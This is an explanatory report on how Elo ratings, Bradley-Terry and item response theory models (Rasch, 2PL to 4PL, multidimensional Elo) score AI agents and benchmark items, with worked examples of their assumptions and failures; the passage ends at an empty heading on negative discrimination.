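# Item response theory and multidimensional alternatives to Elo scores for AI agents and tasks

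## What are Elo scores and item response models, and how are they related?

Elo scores and item response models both estimate strength from a record of results. An Elo score, which comes from chess, rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is surprising. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, is a family of statistical models that predict the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. Researchers now use both on AI systems. The simplest IRT model and the Elo system use the same formula but estimate strength from the results in different ways.

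In this report, an agent is whatever attempts a question or task, usually an AI system but sometimes a person. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call it a "respondent" or "test-taker". An item is a single question or task that an agent either passes or fails.

### The response matrix

Both methods can work from the same table, the response matrix. It has one row per agent and one column per item, with a 1 for a pass, a 0 for a failure and a gap where the agent never tried the item. Here is a made-up example:

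| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent D | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |

Agent A passed four items out of five and agent D one out of four, so A looks stronger. Items 4 and 5 look hard, since three of the four agents failed each of them. But the results don't follow this order perfectly, because B passed item 4, which A failed. A model of such data therefore has to predict the chance of a pass and treat the remaining variation as random.

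Real matrices are larger. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven AI agents on 250 items. In each item, the agent had to find and repair security flaws planted in real software. Every agent attempted every item four times, so each cell of the matrix holds a count from 0 to 4.

Counting passes is a fair way to compare agents if they all attempt the same items. If they don't, the count can mislead, because an agent that attempted mostly easy items will look too good. The remedy is to estimate the difficulty of the items and the ability of the agents together. Psychometricians call these quantities latent traits, which analysts infer from the pattern of passes and failures because they can't observe them directly.

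An agent's position on the trait is its ability (θ). An item's difficulty (b) is the ability at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing it, so abilities and difficulties lie on the same scale. The scale is measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). An agent whose ability equals an item's difficulty has odds of 1, or 0 logits. An agent one logit above the item has odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of passing, and an agent one logit below it has a 27% chance.

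### The Elo formula, with an item as the opponent

In chess, two players with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ meet, and the system first computes an expected score for player A:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Leaving draws aside, this is the chance that A wins. After the game A's rating changes in proportion to the gap between the actual score $S_A$ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected one:

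$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

The constant K sets how far a single game can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the sum of all ratings never changes. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them.

The formula also works when the opponent is a test item instead of a player. *Dynamic Parameter Estimation in Student Monitoring Systems* (Brinkhuis and Maris, 2009) uses it this way, counting a student's correct answer as a win over the item. The same approach works for AI agents. An agent wins if it passes an item and loses if it fails, and the item's rating is its difficulty.

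Suppose an agent rated 1600 attempts an item rated 1500. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.562, so the expected score is 1/1.562 = 0.64. With K = 32, a pass moves each rating by 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points, which puts the agent at 1611.5 and the item at 1488.5. A failure moves each by 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points, which puts the agent at 1579.5 and the item at 1520.5. A failure moves the ratings further because it is the less likely result. If the true chance of a pass is 64%, the expected change in each rating is zero at these ratings.

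### The Bradley-Terry and Rasch models

Elo's rule is a recipe for updating. The statistical model underneath it is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive strength π and sets the chance that i beats j at i's share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_i - x_j)}}, \qquad \pi = e^{x}$$

The second form follows from the first on dividing top and bottom by $\pi_i$ and writing each strength as a power of e. The Rasch model, the simplest member of the IRT family, gives the chance that an agent passes an item:

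$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Put θ for $x_i$ and b for $x_j$ and the two are identical. What changes is the fixture list. In a chess league anyone can meet anyone, while in a response matrix agents meet only items, and two agents can be compared only through the items that connect them. (Fuller IRT models add a discrimination parameter for how steeply an item's curve rises and a guessing parameter for lucky answers.)

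The chess formula has the same form, with base 10 and a divisor of 400 in place of base e. Pelanek (2016), in *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems*, gives a historical reason for these two constants: they kept the new chess ratings compatible with the previous system. Since $10^{d/400} = e^{d \ln 10/400}$, one logit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

| Agent's lead over the item, in Elo points | In logits | Odds of a pass | Chance of a pass |
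|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to their matrix, which placed agents and items on a common scale. They sorted the eleven agents into three tiers. On the item of median difficulty, the model predicts a 77% chance of a pass for the top tier, 61% for the middle and 42% for the lowest. In logits, the top tier is 1.21 above that item and the lowest tier is 0.32 below it, so the two tiers are about 1.5 logits, or 266 Elo points, apart. The fit also put 66 of the 250 items above the ability of the strongest agent (between 48 and 78 when they refitted the model to resampled data), so the model predicts that even that agent will fail those items more often than not. The model ranks the agents in the same order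 as their plain pass rates, as a Rasch model always does when every agent has attempted every item equally often.

### Local independence

The Rasch formula gives the probability of one cell of the matrix. Extending it to the whole matrix requires assuming local independence, which means that results on different items are independent given the agents' abilities. Across a group of agents, the results on two items will usually correlate because able agents tend to pass both. Under local independence, ability accounts for all of that correlation, so once an agent's ability is known, its pass on item 1 doesn't help predict its result on item 2. An agent with a 64% chance of passing each of two items then has a 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% chance of passing both, and the probability of the entire matrix is the product of the probabilities of its cells.

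The independence assumption fails when items share something besides the trait. If two items are near-copies, an agent that passes one will almost always pass the other. Its chance of passing both is then close to its chance of passing just one of them, and the model counts one piece of evidence twice. Several items may also require a web browser, and an agent that cannot operate one will fail them all, whatever its general ability. In the browser case, adding a second ability to the model can restore independence, which is one reason to use models with more than one dimension.

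Repeated attempts raise the same difficulty. *CWE-bench* models an agent's four attempts at an item as independent draws with the same chance of success. Two agents of similar ability should then have similar numbers of items that they pass on some attempts and fail on others. Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 67% of its attempts, had 66 such items, while GPT-6 Astra, which passed 64%, had only 44. That gap looks rather large to be due to chance. Safety filters may partly explain it, though the paper doesn't test this. An attempt stopped by a filter counts as a failure, and a filter that stops one attempt at an item will probably stop the other three.

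### Elo as a running estimate of the Rasch model

Given local independence, fitting the model means looking for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed matrix most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. They work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product over cells into a sum with one term per result. Write y for the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and p for the Rasch chance of a pass. The term for that result is

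$$\ell = y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p) = y(\theta - b) - \ln\left(1 + e^{\theta - b}\right)$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = y - p, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = -(y - p)$$

So the slope of the log-likelihood is just the gap between the actual and the expected outcome. To make the observed result more probable, take a small step of size k uphill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + k\,(y - p), \qquad b \leftarrow b - k\,(y - p)$$

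This is the Elo update. A K of 32 Elo points corresponds to k = 32/173.7, or 0.184 logits. The pass in the worked example raises the agent's ability by 0.184 × 0.36 = 0.066 logits, the same 11.5 Elo points as before.

Researchers have rediscovered this identity several times. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step, the basic form of the method used to train neural networks, and *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) identifies K with the learning rate. The match is exact only for the logistic curve. Elo began with the normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that the true gradient for that curve contains an extra factor that varies with the rating gap, which Elo's rule leaves out.

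A full maximum-likelihood fit goes through the results repeatedly until the estimates stop changing. Elo uses each result once and then discards it, so it needs very little computation and stores only one number for each agent and each item. However, Elo ratings depend on the order in which the results arrive, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prefers a Bradley-Terry fit wherever the complete record is available.

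A fixed K also means that the ratings never settle. In simulations by Brinkhuis and Maris, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true value, however many results arrive. They also found that with the logistic formula, even the long-run average of the estimate generally differs from the true gap between the two sides for any K above zero, although they used a greatly exaggerated K to make the error easy to see.

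Pelanek used simulated students to compare three ways of estimating the difficulty of 150 items: the raw share of correct answers, an Elo system whose steps shrank as answers accumulated, and a standard maximum-likelihood fit. He drew abilities and difficulties at random and generated between 10 and 100 answers per student from the Rasch model. When students got items at random, all three methods did about equally well. When the software matched items to each student's level, the share of correct answers was a poor measure of difficulty however many students took part, while Elo was nearly as accurate as maximum likelihood. Once the difficulties were known, ten answers per new student were enough for estimated abilities to correlate at 0.8 with true abilities.

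This is good evidence that Elo and a Rasch fit recover much the same thing, but it is no evidence that real data follow the Rasch model, because Pelanek generated his data from that model. *Keeping Elo alive* (2025), a later simulation study, reports worse results for matched items. If the software picks items by their current ratings and updates the difficulties along with the abilities, the spread of the ratings grows artificially over time and the ratings fail to converge. The two findings are probably consistent, because Pelanek scored his methods by rank correlation, which doesn't change when the scale stretches, as long as the order stays the same. The stretching is therefore tolerable for someone who only wants a ranking, but not for someone who wants to read a 200-point lead as a 76% chance of a pass.

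If all of a benchmark's results are already available and the agents don't change from one item to the next, the running estimate has little advantage over fitting the model to all the results at once. It is more useful when results arrive one at a time or when ability changes along the way, as a student's can.

### Leaderboards of votes

The best-known Elo-type scores in AI measure which language models' answers people prefer. On the platform that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two language models and votes for the better one. Both competitors are models, so the prompt has no rating, and nobody checks whether either answer is correct. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that the platform started with running Elo scores and later moved to Bradley-Terry scores because they are better statistical estimates.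 *MedArena* (2026) collects clinicians' votes and reports both kinds of score.

Voting leaderboards use the same arithmetic as a matrix of agents and items, so a lead of 400 points again means odds of about 10 to 1. But these are the odds that a voter prefers one model's answer to another's, rather than that an agent passes an item. A score of 1500 on a voting leaderboard therefore isn't comparable to a score of 1500 from a response matrix, and a leaderboard of votes can't show which prompts were hard. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes more generally that ordinary Elo, computed from head-to-head results, doesn't model the tasks.

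### Where the methods came from

The formula they share is older than both Elo ratings and item response theory. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 for scoring tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised his system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. Chess organisations calculated the ratings by hand from printed tables, and the simple update was a large part of the system's appeal.

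IRT emerged separately from Elo scores in the 1950s and 1960s. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, wanted to compare people in a way that did not depend on which questions they answered. Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, developed more general models for large-scale examinations. The methods became widely used only in the late 1970s and 1980s, when personal computers could fit the models. Admissions tests such as the GRE now use them.

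Elo scores and item response models came together in teaching software. Brinkhuis and Maris worked at Cito, the Dutch institute for test development, and wanted to follow pupils' progress without refitting a model after each answer. Math Garden, a Dutch system for practising arithmetic, adopted an extended Elo rule, as did Outline Maps, a Czech site for learning geography. By 2016, Outline Maps had collected more than 15 million answers from over 100,000 students on about 1,200 places.

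Machine learning researchers began using IRT at about the same time. The first studies, in 2015 and 2016, treated classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) as the test-takers and the examples as the items. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, then applied IRT to game-playing agents, with each Atari game as an item. They wanted to account for difficulty because an agent that handles every easy game but fails the hard ones can have the same average score as one that excels at a few hard games but fails easy ones.

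## What does a single scale of ability and difficulty assume?

In the Rasch model, as in an Elo system with items for opponents, the chance of a pass depends only on the gap between the agent's number and the item's. This works if the agents' true pass rates, meaning the rates they would reach over very many attempts, meet three conditions:

1. Every item ranks the agents in the same order. If one agent is likelier than another to pass item 1, it is likelier to pass every other item too.
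2. Every agent finds the items difficult in the same order.
3. The gap between two agents, measured in logits, is the same on every item.

The third condition implies the other two, but agents can meet the first two and still fail the third. *Child development with the D-score*, a guide to scoring young children's progress, lists the first two among five requirements for "invariant measurement", in which a comparison of two people doesn't depend on which items are in the test. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series* (Myszkowski, 2020) describes a family of models whose weaker version needs only the first condition and whose stricter version needs the first two. These models can rank agents, but they can't measure how far apart the agents are. The Rasch model and Elo do measure these distances, and they need the third condition to do so.

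### Equal gaps in logits

The third condition follows directly from the Rasch formula. Taking the log odds of a pass removes the curve and leaves a subtraction, $\text{logit}\,P = \theta - b$. For agents A and B on any item j,

$$\text{logit}\,P_{Aj} - \text{logit}\,P_{Bj} = (\theta_A - b_j) - (\theta_B - b_j) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

An item's difficulty cancels when two agents are compared on it, so if A's odds of passing are three times B's on one item, they are three times B's on every item. Subtracting an agent's log-odds on item $k$ from its log-odds on item $j$ leaves $b_k - b_j$, so the order of difficulty is also the same for every agent. Rasch wanted comparisons of this kind, and according to *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice*, he called them specific objectivity.

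To check a table of pass rates, convert each rate to logits and subtract one row from another. These two made-up agents pass the check:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Agent Q | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Gap in percentage points | 15 | 23 | 15 |
| Gap in logits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The gap has to stay constant in logits, but it should vary in percentage points because pass rates bunch up near 0% and 100%.

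Now suppose that P passes two other items 90% and 60% of the time, and Q passes them 80% and 20% of the time. P does better on both items, and both agents do worse on the second. But the gap between the agents is 0.81 logits on the first item and 1.79 on the second, so no pair of abilities can reproduce these pass rates. Letting some items discriminate more sharply than others can repair this mild failure. A crossing, where P does better on one item and Q does better on another, is more serious because no single order of the agents is correct for both items.

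### Two agents with opposite strengths

Take two new agents and a benchmark that consists half of coding tasks and half of visual puzzles:

| | Coding tasks | Visual puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Agent B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| A's lead in logits | +2.77 | −2.77 | 0 |

A is 482 Elo points ahead on coding and 482 behind on puzzles. Similarly, people and AI models have at times ranked in one order on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and in the opposite order on GPQA's science questions.

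Fitting a Rasch model to this table by maximum likelihood makes each agent's predicted passes equal its actual passes, and the same holds for each item. A and B have equal totals, so they get equal abilities. Coding tasks and puzzles also have equal totals, so they get equal difficulties. Each ability equals each difficulty, so the model predicts a 50% chance of a pass in every cell.

Log loss measures how bad this is. It is the average of −ln p over all results, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. Predicting 50% everywhere gives −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Predicting the true rates gives −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. No choice of one ability per agent and one difficulty per item gets below 0.69 here, however much data there is.

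A user with coding work would see two agents with the same rating. Picking one at random gives an expected pass rate of 50%, while picking A gives 80%. A user with both kinds of work loses just as much by using one agent for everything, since sending the coding to A and the puzzles to B passes 80% of all the tasks. Someone choosing items for a new test has the same problem, because the difficulties don't show that the coding tasks are easy for A and hard for B.

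Ratings can mislead users more when the benchmark has more items of one kind than the other. If three quarters of the items are coding tasks, A passes 65% overall and B passes 35%. The best fit then puts A 1.24 logits, or 215 Elo points, ahead on every item. A user with visual puzzles who trusts this rating will choose A, which passes 20% of them, over B, which passes 80%. That user would do better to ignore the ratings. If three quarters of the items are puzzles instead, B leads by 215 points. The agents are the same in both cases, so the rating here partly measures the mix of items in the benchmark.

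*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed "Nash averaging" to remove the influence of the task mix. The method imagines a contest in which one side picks a blend of agents and the other picks the blend of tasks that is hardest for them. Scores are then averaged using the blends at which neither side gains by changing its choice. In the example, coding and puzzles each get half the weight, and A and B tie at 50%, however many coding tasks someone adds. That is fairer than a 215-point lead, but a tie doesn't help the user choose. The method can also give some tasks no weight, which *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls "adversarial task selection".

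Many followers of Rasch would say that a test that fails the check isn't measuring one thing, and that the test should be changed instead of the model, here by giving coding and puzzles separate scales. This is a good answer when the kinds of item are obvious in advance. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, reject the common scale. They argue that the disposition to succeed at tasks belongs to an agent together with its context, just as a battery has no disposition to light a bulb without a wire and a socket, and they conclude that intelligence is "incommensurable among agents". That conclusion seems too strong for a benchmark that fixes the tools and the setting, where the logit check can show whether one scale is adequate, but it is a fair warning to anyone who applies a rating in a different setting.

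### Real crossings and chance

The example uses true rates, but a real response matrix contains only passes and failures, and many apparent reversals in it are luck. If two agents are one logit apart and an item's difficulty lies halfway between them, the stronger agent fails the item 38% of the time and the weaker one passes it 38% of the time. The weaker agent therefore passes while the stronger fails in about 14% of cases, even when the Rasch model is exactly right.

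Harmless reversals are common in Myszkowski's data. He analysed the answers of 499 students to twelve items from Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. Students passed a harder item and failed an easier one 2,021 times, about four times per student. His overall statistic for whether the items keep the same order of difficulty for everyone was still 0.475, which counts as medium support (0.4 to 0.5), while values below 0.3 count as failure. To test for real violations, he grouped students by their scores on the remaining items and checked whether pass rates broke the expected pattern by more than chance would explain.

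Agents can be compared in a similar way, over groups of similar items. A logit estimated from n independent results with success rate p has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, and the squared standard errors of two agents add when one logit is subtracted from the other. With ten coding tasks and ten puzzles, each of the 2.77-logit gaps between A and B has a standard error of about 1.1. Both gaps are about two and a half standard errors from zero, in opposite directions, so twenty items would probably be enough to detect this crossing. If the rates were 60% and 40% instead of 80% and 20%, each gap would be 0.81 logits, which is less than one standard error with ten items of each kind. Reaching two standard errors would take about 50 items of each kind.

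Fixing the groups before anyone looks at the results avoids choosing them to fit chance differences. Eleven agents form 55 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level, two or three of those pairs would seem to differ on any given contrast even if none did.

When nobody knows how to group the items, the analyst can use the model's misfit to split them. *A Rasch Analysis of the Charcot-Marie-Tooth Neuropathy Score*, which examines a severity scale for a nerve disease, describes the usual routine. The analyst fits the model and calculates the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted results. The analyst then divides the items into two sets using principal component analysis, which finds the strongest shared pattern in the residuals, estimates each person's ability once from each set, and tests whether the two estimates differ. If fewer than 5% of these tests are significant,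 the data support a single dimension. In the example, the routine would put coding tasks in one set and puzzles in the other, and both agents would get clearly different abilities from the two sets. Because the analyst uses the same results to choose the split and to test it, a share slightly above 5% is weak evidence against one dimension.

### Cycles in games between agents

So far, agents have been compared by their results on items, which Balduzzi and colleagues call agent-against-task data. In what they call agent-against-agent data, both the rows and the columns of the table are agents, and each cell holds the rate at which the row agent beats the column agent. The counterpart of a crossing in such data is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each move beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so Elo rates all three equally and predicts a 50% chance of winning for every match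 between different moves, although the true chance is always 0% or 100%.

The check is again a sum of logits. A set of Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates only if, for any three players i, j and k,

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} + \ln\frac{p_{jk}}{p_{kj}} + \ln\frac{p_{ki}}{p_{ik}} = 0$$

Under Elo, for any three players A, B and C, A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C must equal A's advantage over C. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) counts n(n−1)/2 separate win rates among n players, but only n−1 free ratings to describe them. With eight players, Elo has seven free ratings to describe 28 win rates.

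Two agents with opposite strengths form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, with tasks among the players. The shortest possible cycle has four steps, because agents are matched only against tasks. With agents A and B, A beats the coding tasks, the coding tasks beat B, B beats the puzzles, and the puzzles beat A. Each advantage is 1.39 logits, and the four add up to 5.55, whereas on a single scale they would have to add up to zero.

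Some real agents do form cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues took published win rates for eight Go programs, among them two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo that relied on different neural networks (a value network, which judges positions, and a policy network, which proposes moves) and an older program called Zen:

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
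| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches.

### Multidimensional Elo

The obvious remedy is to give each player several ratings and add them up with fixed weights. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this changes nothing, because a weighted sum is still a single number. The extra ratings have to count differently against different opponents. Their multidimensional Elo (mElo) therefore keeps the ordinary rating r and adds a short list of numbers c for each player, which interacts with the opponent's list. With two extra numbers, $c_i = (x_i, y_i)$, the prediction is

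$$\hat p_{ij} = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j\big) $$

where σ is the logistic curve of the Rasch formula. Larger versions add further pairs of the same form. Swapping the players reverses the sign of the new term, as it should, since one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage.

If the lists are drawn as arrows from the origin, the term equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from i's arrow to j's. To represent rock-paper-scissors, we can set all the ratings to zero and space three arrows of length 2 evenly around a circle, in the order rock, scissors, paper. Each move then has an advantage of 2 × 2 × sin 120° = 3.46 logits over the next, or a 97% chance of winning, and paper has the same advantage over rock.

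On the eight Go programs, mElo with two extra numbers lowered the log loss from 1.41 to 1.27. But both figures measure fit to the observed table, which a model with three numbers per player should fit better than a model with one. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) ran a harder test by hiding 20% of the match-ups in a range of games and predicting them. A relative of mElo with two numbers per player predicted better on average than mElo with more numbers. In two games of pure noise, extra numbers made the predictions worse.

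Bertrand and colleagues also showed that Elo can predict the wrong winner even without a cycle. Suppose player 1 beats each of two others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best, since it beats both others more often than it loses. But if all play each other equally often, player 2 wins 70% of its games and player 1 only 55%, so Elo ranks player 2 first and wrongly favors it when players 1 and 2 meet. Their system gives each player a strength u and a consistency v, and sets the advantage of i over j at $v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)$ logits. A player with low consistency has results closer to 50% against everyone, as player 1 does here.

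Chance can produce cycles as easily as crossings. When Bertrand and colleagues analysed online chess between strong players, they recovered a fully consistent order only after restricting the data to pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II, a strategy game, still looked less orderly than chess when they kept only pairs with over 200 meetings. Chance may also explain inconsistent choices by language models acting as judges. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites a finding that their pairwise choices are more often inconsistent when the things compared are close in quality, which is also where random error would reverse the most choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares the inconsistencies in a model's choices with those in simulated choices that follow one ranking plus noise. It finds more inconsistencies than noise would explain, for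 example in the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

### What a single scale has in its favour

Agents A and B are an extreme case. Suppose instead that agent C passes 80% of coding tasks and 60% of puzzles, and agent D passes 60% and 50%. C leads D by 0.98 logits on coding and 0.41 on puzzles, so the third condition fails here too. But the best one-scale fit predicts 77% and 63% for C, and 63% and 47% for D. Each prediction is off by about three percentage points, and the fit's log loss is 0.637, compared with 0.635 for the true rates. When scores on different kinds of task correlate strongly, as they do across many AI benchmarks, most pairs of agents look more like C and D than like A and B.

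A single scale also needs little data. For the eleven agents and 250 items of CWE-bench, the Rasch model estimates 260 free parameters. Adding a second ability, with a loading for each item, would roughly double that number, and the data would still come from only eleven agents. A single number is also easier to read than the alternative Bertrand and colleagues propose, as they concede.

The best evidence for using a simple model comes from *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025). They tested whether eight real datasets, seven from games and one from Chatbot Arena votes, follow the Bradley-Terry model. They fitted ratings to one part of each dataset, then checked whether those ratings improved predictions on the rest when used alongside a new set of ratings. If the model were right, the first ratings would not improve the predictions, but the test rejected the model on all eight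 datasets. This doesn't prove that cycles are common, since players' skills also change over time and most pairs of players never meet.

They then predicted each result from the results before it. A system with a single strength per player (Elo or its relatives Glicko and TrueSkill) had the lowest log loss on seven of the eight datasets. Plain Elo had a lower loss than a version of mElo on five, including Chatbot Arena (0.6607 against 0.6611). The exception was Hearthstone, a card game, where mElo had the lowest loss (0.6847 against 0.6898). The Hearthstone data had only 27 players, with over 4,600 games each, while most of the other games had thousands of players, with about 40 to 200 games each.

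Tang and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between two errors. A simple model misrepresents the structure of the data, while a complex one estimates its extra parameters poorly unless it has many results. In their simulations, the estimation error was the larger of the two when each player had few games, and the complex models did better once games were plentiful. Chatbot Arena doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because its 129 models already had about 23,000 votes each. Its departures from a single scale are probably too small for the extra parameters to help much.

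## How far can a one-dimensional model be loosened?

An analyst can loosen the Rasch model by giving each item up to three more parameters while keeping a single ability for each agent. The gap between two agents can then differ from item to item, and the order of item difficulty can differ between agents. But an agent that is better on one item still has to be better on all of them. A one-dimensional model can avoid this only by letting some items get easier as ability falls, and that works only in special cases.

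### The 2PL, 3PL and 4PL

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the item's discrimination, a:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Each additional unit of ability now raises the log-odds of success on an item by *a*, so a higher *a* makes the curve steeper. Setting *a* = 1 for every item gives the Rasch model. Real items often differ in steepness, and researchers rejected the assumption of equal discriminations (equal *a*) on eight safety benchmarks.

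Even a very weak agent passes some multiple-choice items by luck, and even a very strong one sometimes slips. The four-parameter model (4PL) therefore squeezes the curve between a floor c and a ceiling d:

$$P(\text{pass}) = c + (d - c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Psychometricians call c the guessing parameter and 1 − d the slip parameter. The three-parameter model (3PL) keeps the floor c and sets the ceiling d to 1. At θ = b, the chance of a pass is halfway between c and d, which is 62.5% for a four-option item with c = 0.25 and d = 1.

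Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted a 4PL to the results of 12 language models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate each agent's ability and another to estimate each item's four parameters. The average floor, c, was 0.24 on MMLU and 0.26 on ARC-C, two multiple-choice benchmarks, and 0.06 on Chinese SimpleQA, where the language models write their own answers. So on average c behaves like guessing, though it may not on single items. For example, c was 0.75 for one four-option question about memory, which the authors suspect was in the training data.

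The ceiling is also ambiguous. It averaged only 0.50 on TheoremQA, a set of science questions. The authors attribute this to vague or flawed questions, but it could equally mean that none of the 12 language models was able enough to pass.

### Difficulty that depends on ability

Compare a steep item (a = 2, b = 0.5) with a flat one (a = 0.5, b = 0):

| Ability | Steep item | Flat item |
|---|---|---|
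| θ = −1 | 5% | 38% |
| θ = 0.67 | 58% | 58% |
| θ = 2 | 95% | 73% |

The steep item is harder than the flat one for the weak agent and easier for the strong agent. The two agents are 6 logits apart on the steep item and 1.5 logits apart on the flat one. The 2PL can therefore correct the mild failure in the previous section, where P led Q by 0.81 logits on one item and 1.79 on another. If the discriminations of those two items are in the ratio 0.81 to 1.79, the model reproduces all four pass rates exactly.

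If an item's curve is almost flat, its difficulty means very little. Suppose an agent with θ = 0 passes an item 60% of the time. With a = 0.5 the difficulty is −0.8, but with a = 0.05 it is −8.1, because difficulty is the ability at which the pass rate is 50%, and a flatter curve reaches 50% much further from θ = 0. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one such item can dominate the average difficulty of a subject.

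### Weighted scores

The 2PL also changes which results count most. Under local independence, the part of an agent's log-likelihood that depends on its ability is

$$\theta \sum_j a_j y_j \;-\; \sum_j \ln\left(1 + e^{a_j(\theta - b_j)}\right)$$

The agent's results enter only through the first sum, which adds up the discriminations of the items it passed. In the Rasch model every discrimination is 1, so the sum is just the number of passes, and equal totals on the same items give equal abilities. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves the converse. Given local independence, if the number of passes holds all the information the results contain about ability, then the Rasch model must be the right one. Anyone who treats an average score as a complete summary of a benchmark makes the same assumption.

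Suppose one agent passes only the steep item above and another passes only the flat one. The Rasch model rates them equal. Given the item parameters, the 2PL estimates the first agent's ability at 1.31 and the second's at −0.42. Two results are far too few for a serious estimate, but the 2PL weights items the same way on a long test.

Difficulty doesn't affect these weights, so among agents that attempted the same items, a pass on a hard item counts no more than a pass on an easy item with the same discrimination. Difficulty does matter in the 3PL, because a weak agent's pass may be luck. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, a result counts 0.80 times as much as in the 2PL for an agent whose ability equals the item's difficulty, and only 0.17 times as much for an agent three units below it.

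Weighting makes the ability estimates more precise if the discriminations are right. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares 2PL discrimination estimates for MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated into several languages. The correlation between two languages' estimates for the same problems averaged only 0.10, ranging from −0.07 for English and Japanese to 0.28 for German and Russian. The paper concludes that discrimination reflects the wording in each language rather than the underlying problem. That may be too strong, since noisy estimates would also lower the correlations, but either explanation is a reason to be wary of the weights.

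### One order of agents on every item

In all these models, the curve rises with ability as long as a is positive and the ceiling is above the floor, so an agent with a higher θ has a higher chance of passing each item.

A 2PL with positive discriminations has to predict that if one language model is better than another at one task, it is better at every task. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points this out and gives a real counterexample. Two versions of Llama-3-70B, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a difference of seven answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug did better on logical deduction, each a task of 250 items.

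Crossings can also occur within a single task. On 250 items that ask for a humorous edit to a name, two variants of Mistral 7B passed 109 and 113. One was about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. This looks more like a bias toward certain letters than a difference in skill. Luo and colleagues chose these pairs from 1,348 language models as illustrations, so they don't show how common crossings are.

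### Negative discrimination

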